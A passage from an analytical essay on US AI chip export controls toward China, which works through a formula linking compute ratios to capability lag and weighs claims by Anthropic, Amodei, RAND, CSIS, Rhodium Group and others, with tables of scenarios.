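The leader also gains from this ability, probably sooner. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a follower whose models are seven months behind would need about five times as much experiment compute as the leader to learn the same things, so the gap in research would be far wider than the gap in chips.

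But the tasks in *TasteVal* suit AI unusually well, with quick experiments and a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The multiplier also measures time saved on one chip, and a developer running thousands of chips in parallel might save less. The models' final scores, as distinct from their speed in reaching a given result, have shown no acceleration. Another AI model reviewed 540 of the models' official submissions and found many new combinations of known methods and some modifications of them, but no entirely new component.

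## What claims about export controls assume

Anyone who claims that chip controls work or fail assumes a value for some part of the lag formula. It may be the compute ratio, the growth of effective compute, the delay before methods spread, or the ratio China would have had without controls. Most people in the debate agree that compute improves AI, so much of their disagreement is about these quantities.

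### Who keeps the savings from better methods

DeepSeek's R1 convinced many people in January 2025 that good engineering had made export controls pointless. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when a new method halves the cost of a model, companies reinvest the savings to train a better one. He illustrated this with an invented curve on which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. On that curve, halving costs lets any developer that keeps its budget train a model that solves about six percentage points more of the tasks.

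He also argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly to be expected. He estimated that DeepSeek-V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would have been on trend.

This argument requires that the leader can soon use the same methods and that a better model is still worth paying for, but it doesn't require steep returns to compute. If both conditions hold, efficiency gains don't change the compute ratio. The second condition fails for a buyer who needs only a limited level of capability, such as someone who only wants the abilities that MMLU-Pro measures.

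Some critics of US policy accept this reasoning. The research firm Rhodium Group questioned five assumptions behind the policy shortly after R1's release, but its *Silent Saboteurs* treats better algorithms as a complement to compute, not a replacement for it. Caputo challenges the reasoning more directly, arguing that a pretraining plateau would make the controls useless because more compute would stop producing gains.

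Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the most forceful recent case for the controls, adds the stronger claim that a lead in chips produces a lead in algorithms, because developers with more compute run more experiments and so discover more of them. This is true only if the discoveries stay private for a while. If they spread at once, the leader's extra experiments help its rivals too.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more inventive

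Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently, an effect economists call induced innovation.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of it in research papers and on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major US policy events, developers made more copies ("forks") of language-model projects to work on, with the weekly average per project rising by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the US. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on compressing models, running them efficiently and fine-tuning only a small share of their parameters.

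These are changes in what people worked on, and Jin and colleagues describe them as associations. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and redirected AI research everywhere, perhaps by different amounts in different countries. Copying a project is also quite different from inventing a method, and the study doesn't measure how much capability the extra attention to efficiency produced.

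Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a more careful version of the argument to a US House committee in April 2026. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) describes efficiency as much more central to research in Chinese companies than in American ones, "largely out of necessity". For example, DeepSeek designed a way for models to relate words to each other using less compute, and Z.ai adopted it. But Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term.

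"Speeding up" can mean improving faster than without controls or being more capable than without them. Suppose the controls raise the leader's compute advantage from threefold to tenfold, leaving a Chinese developer with 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but also raise the developer's software progress from threefold to fourfold a year. The developer now improves faster than it would have without controls, but needs just over four years to reach the capability it would have had without them. For most of that time, critics who point to faster progress and supporters who point to lower capability could both be right.

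Narrowing the gap with the leader is harder because the leader can copy. If US companies adopt each Chinese improvement after six months, China's private advantage is limited to six months of extra discoveries. To offset the 3.3-fold loss of compute, those discoveries alone would have to raise efficiency about 11-fold a year, which is more than most estimates of software progress for the entire field.

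Induced innovation in chipmaking could have a more lasting effect, since it lowers the compute ratio itself. Chan reports that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held 90% or more before 2023. Part of that shift happened because Chinese companies could no longer buy certain Nvidia chips, so it doesn't show that China has more compute than it would have had without the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls, but Chan dates China's whole-of-nation effort to the controls of 2018 to 2023. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI for now but perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

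That view now has support on both sides. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who concede that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing and who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed the move to domestic chips.

### A minimum number of chips

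In a separate argument in his January 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Amodei argued that a country can smuggle tens of thousands of chips but probably not millions, so well-enforced controls would determine whether China had such AI at all.

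The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also expects a threshold. Its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. CSIS considered China's total less important than the number of chips China could devote to one model. It estimated that China could match the largest US training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and possibly clusters several times larger. But it expected a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, at which point a patchwork of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips "will hit a wall".

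If capability rises steadily with effective compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips is 11 months behind whether the leader uses 100,000 chips or ten million. The deficit would be a barrier rather than a delay only if some capability required a minimum amount of compute and was worth far more than anything achievable with less.

Even then, the number of chips a given model needs falls as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a model that needs two million chips today will need 500,000 in a year and 125,000 in two. A developer that can't get more than 125,000 chips would build that model two years late. Whether that delay is decisive depends on what the leader does in that time. Amodei acknowledged that a US monopoly might be temporary, but thought AI that helps build better AI could turn it into a lasting advantage.

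As of late 2026, the largest training run with a published chip count was GPT-6 Astra's, which used more than 100,000 GPUs. That is far fewer than millions, though each newer chip does much more computation than an older one. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

### Forecasts in months

AI Futures Project forecast that China would trail the United States by only three to six months through 2028, even though the United States had five times as much compute. It expected the gap to stay small because China would pool its chips. In its scenario, a single Chinese national project has 10% of the world's compute from about 2027, while the largest US project has 15–20%.

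If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a compute ratio of 1.5 to 2 produces a lag of only two to three months. At a ratio of 2, the lag would reach six months only if the Chinese project also received new methods six months late. The forecast therefore depends on Chinese companies successfully pooling their compute and on secrets leaking within about six months. Without pooling, the lag would be eight to 11 months, based on the compute shares that AI Futures Project gave for individual companies (about 1% for DeepSeek and 5–10% for OpenAI).

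Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, predicted in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that the capability gap "should widen" if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. If growth is steady, however, the lag in months lengthens only when the compute ratio rises. Anthropic thinks the ratio is rising, and cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 to 2% in 2027. The measured Chinese lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so a slow increase would be hard to see.

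Anthropic also believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed loopholes in the controls and stopped unauthorised distillation. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. An 11-fold ratio produces a lag of just under 12 months, which matches the low end of that lead.

The upper figure, a 24-month lag, requires a 144-fold compute ratio, or an 11-fold ratio if methods take more than two years to reach China. Slower growth in effective compute would also lengthen the lag, but Anthropic expects progress to accelerate. The two-year lead therefore depends mainly on US companies keeping their discoveries, including those made by AI, to themselves for far longer than they have so far.

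### Total compute and the plan to slow down

Heim's position depends least on how the controls affect a single training run. Even US companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so RAND considers it much easier for the controls to constrain an entire industry, including how many leading companies it supports, than to stop one project. The argument assumes only that the number of AI agents that can run is nearly proportional to the number of chips. Heim overestimated China in predicting that it would probably match US models during 2025, but that error doesn't undermine the argument about deployment.

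In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack applies similar reasoning to a proposal that US companies slow down for safety. Parrack argues that the real US advantage is about nine times the compute, rather than a few months of research, and that better AI increasingly turns compute into speed and manpower.

The lag formula leads to the same conclusion. A ninefold compute ratio gives a lead of almost 11 months. If US companies held their models at one level for six months, much of that lead would disappear, but they would still have nine times the chips. Their next full-scale training runs would restore most of the lead, as long as their methods had kept up. Parrack considers objections to this, including that China might pool its compute when US companies cannot, and that the controls might fail during the slowdown.

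In January 2025, Amodei wanted export controls so that US companies would reach powerful AI first. He now also links them to a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was playing a growing role in building AI, and that developers should slow the improvement of their models without giving up the US lead. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres.

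This version relies more on the controls, because the leader would be giving up some of its own speed. It also matters more whether AI that builds its own successors would give the first country to have it a decisive lead or would have gradual effects. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) identifies this as the main question. A country with more chips can recover the months it loses to a slowdown if the effects are gradual, but even a few lost months might be impossible to recover if the lead is decisive.

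### How many chips the rules keep out

Rhodium Group's own doubts have mostly been about the supply of chips. In early 2025 it judged that it was still unclear whether the controls would put China far behind in AI. Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips with older equipment, and the Netherlands and Japan still allowed their companies to service machines in those factories. Rhodium cited a press report that the share of usable chips on one Huawei production line had risen from 20% to 40% in a year.

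The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has since reported that Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly a million H100s.

Rhodium Group has now estimated what different policies would do to the ratio. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies rent chips through large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops remote access and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences, which doubles the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how well China's own chip production goes:

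| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio under a transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Ratio under strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |
| Lag added by strict enforcement | 6 months | 2.5 months |

The last row applies the lag formula, assuming that effective compute grows twelvefold a year and that training compute changes in proportion to the national totals. Strict enforcement with fast Chinese production leaves the same compute ratio as a transactional policy with slow production. If strict controls lead China to build its chip industry quickly, as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and other opponents argue, they could add nothing to the lag.

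### "Chinese models are close, so compute does not matter"

AI Frontiers came close to making this inference in July 2025. It concluded from benchmark results that chip shortages had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models, though it listed the future of scaling laws among its uncertainties.

The inference doesn't account for how fast the leader's effective compute has been growing. At twelvefold a year, the average Chinese lag of seven months implies that Chinese models have a quarter of the leader's effective compute, so a short lag can mean a large compute deficit.

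People can also easily overestimate the deficit a particular developer faced. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips put it within a factor of two or three of the major US companies. A deficit of that size should cause a lag of three to five months, but he put V3 seven to ten months behind. On those figures, DeepSeek's success is very weak evidence of how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' chips would do.

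### "Compute matters, so the controls explain the lag"

Supporters often say the controls have worked without estimating how much compute Chinese developers would have had otherwise. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), called the controls a "major contributor" to the US lead, and Anthropic described them as "incredibly successful". Both judgements require such an estimate, and neither text gives one.

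The main alternative explanation for the compute deficit is a lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never a problem for his company, but the bans on advanced chips were.

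AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies did in 2025. Together these estimates imply a US-to-Chinese compute ratio of 6.4, or a lag of nine months. Without the higher prices, the ratio would be 4 and the lag just under seven months. By this rough calculation, the controls account for a little over two of the nine months.

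That share is too low if the controls also discouraged spending, as McGuire believes. If Chinese companies would have spent twice as much without the controls, the controls account for five to six months of the lag. Both estimates are consistent with the same lag and returns to compute.

Claims limited to *controllable* factors avoid some of this difficulty. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant *controllable* factor that could let China close the gap. Chhabra (2025) could be right even if capital explains more of the present lag, because Washington can restrict exports much more easily than it can restrict Chinese investment or talent.

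Events in late 2026 will make it harder to separate these causes. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and US companies closing off several methods Chinese developers have relied on, just as the new rule on rented chips takes effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under the combined pressure on chips and distillation.

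If the compute ratio doubles from 6 to 12 just as distillation, which had been halving the effective ratio, stops, the effective ratio rises from 3 to 12 and the lag grows by almost seven months. The chip controls account for only half of that increase. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up through distillation. Chip controls would address that problem only indirectly, by leaving those rivals less compute to train on what they had copied.

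### What moves the answer

The table starts from a hypothetical case in which the controls raise the compute ratio from 3 to 10. Compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, so the added lag is ln(10/3) / ln 12 years, or about six months. The score column uses the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro and an assumed score of 80% for the leader. The last column shows how many agents a follower could run if the leader ran 1,000 copies of the same model.

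| Assumption | Lag added by the controls | Follower's score, without and with controls | Follower's agents, without and with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated case | 6 months | 73%, 64% | 333, 100 |
| Software improves 2-fold a year | 7 months | 73%, 64% | 333, 100 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 4 months | 73%, 64% | 333, 100 |
| Controls also delay new methods by six months | 8 months | 73%, 60% | 333, 58 |
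| Controls prompt distillation that halves the effective ratio | 2 months | 73%, 70% | 333, 100 |
| Compute grows 1.5-fold a year | 10 months | 73%, 64% | 333, 100 |
| Compute grows 1.5-fold and software 1.4-fold | 20 months | 73%, 64% | 333, 100 |
| Ratio without controls would have been 7 | 2 months | 67%, 64% | 143, 100 |
| Ratio without controls would have been 1 | 11 months | 80%, 64% | 1,000, 100 |

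Delay and distillation change the effect of the controls only if the controls cause them. A follower that would have received new methods six months late anyway has a longer lag in both cases, so the controls still add six months. The same applies to distillation that a developer would have done with plenty of chips. (The figure of 58 agents assumes that methods for running models also improve threefold a year and arrive equally late.)

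A general slowdown increases the lag the most, from 6 months to 20 if software slows along with compute. But it doesn't change the follower's score or its number of agents.

Distillation has the largest effect on the score if the ratio without controls is taken as given. If distillation cut the effective ratio from 10 to 3, the controls would not change the follower's score or lag, but the follower would still run only 100 agents instead of 333. Heim's argument about total compute therefore depends much less on these assumptions than any forecast about the best model does.

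Steeper or flatter returns to compute change the follower's score but not the lag. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found among the larger models from major developers, the controls would lower the follower's score from 76% to 71%, a loss of five points instead of nine.

The ratio China would have had without the controls matters most overall, because it changes all three results. Between the last two rows, the added lag ranges from two months to 11, the loss on the test from three points to 16, and the loss of agents from 43 to 900. Better measurements of returns to compute cannot narrow these ranges, because they depend on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought.
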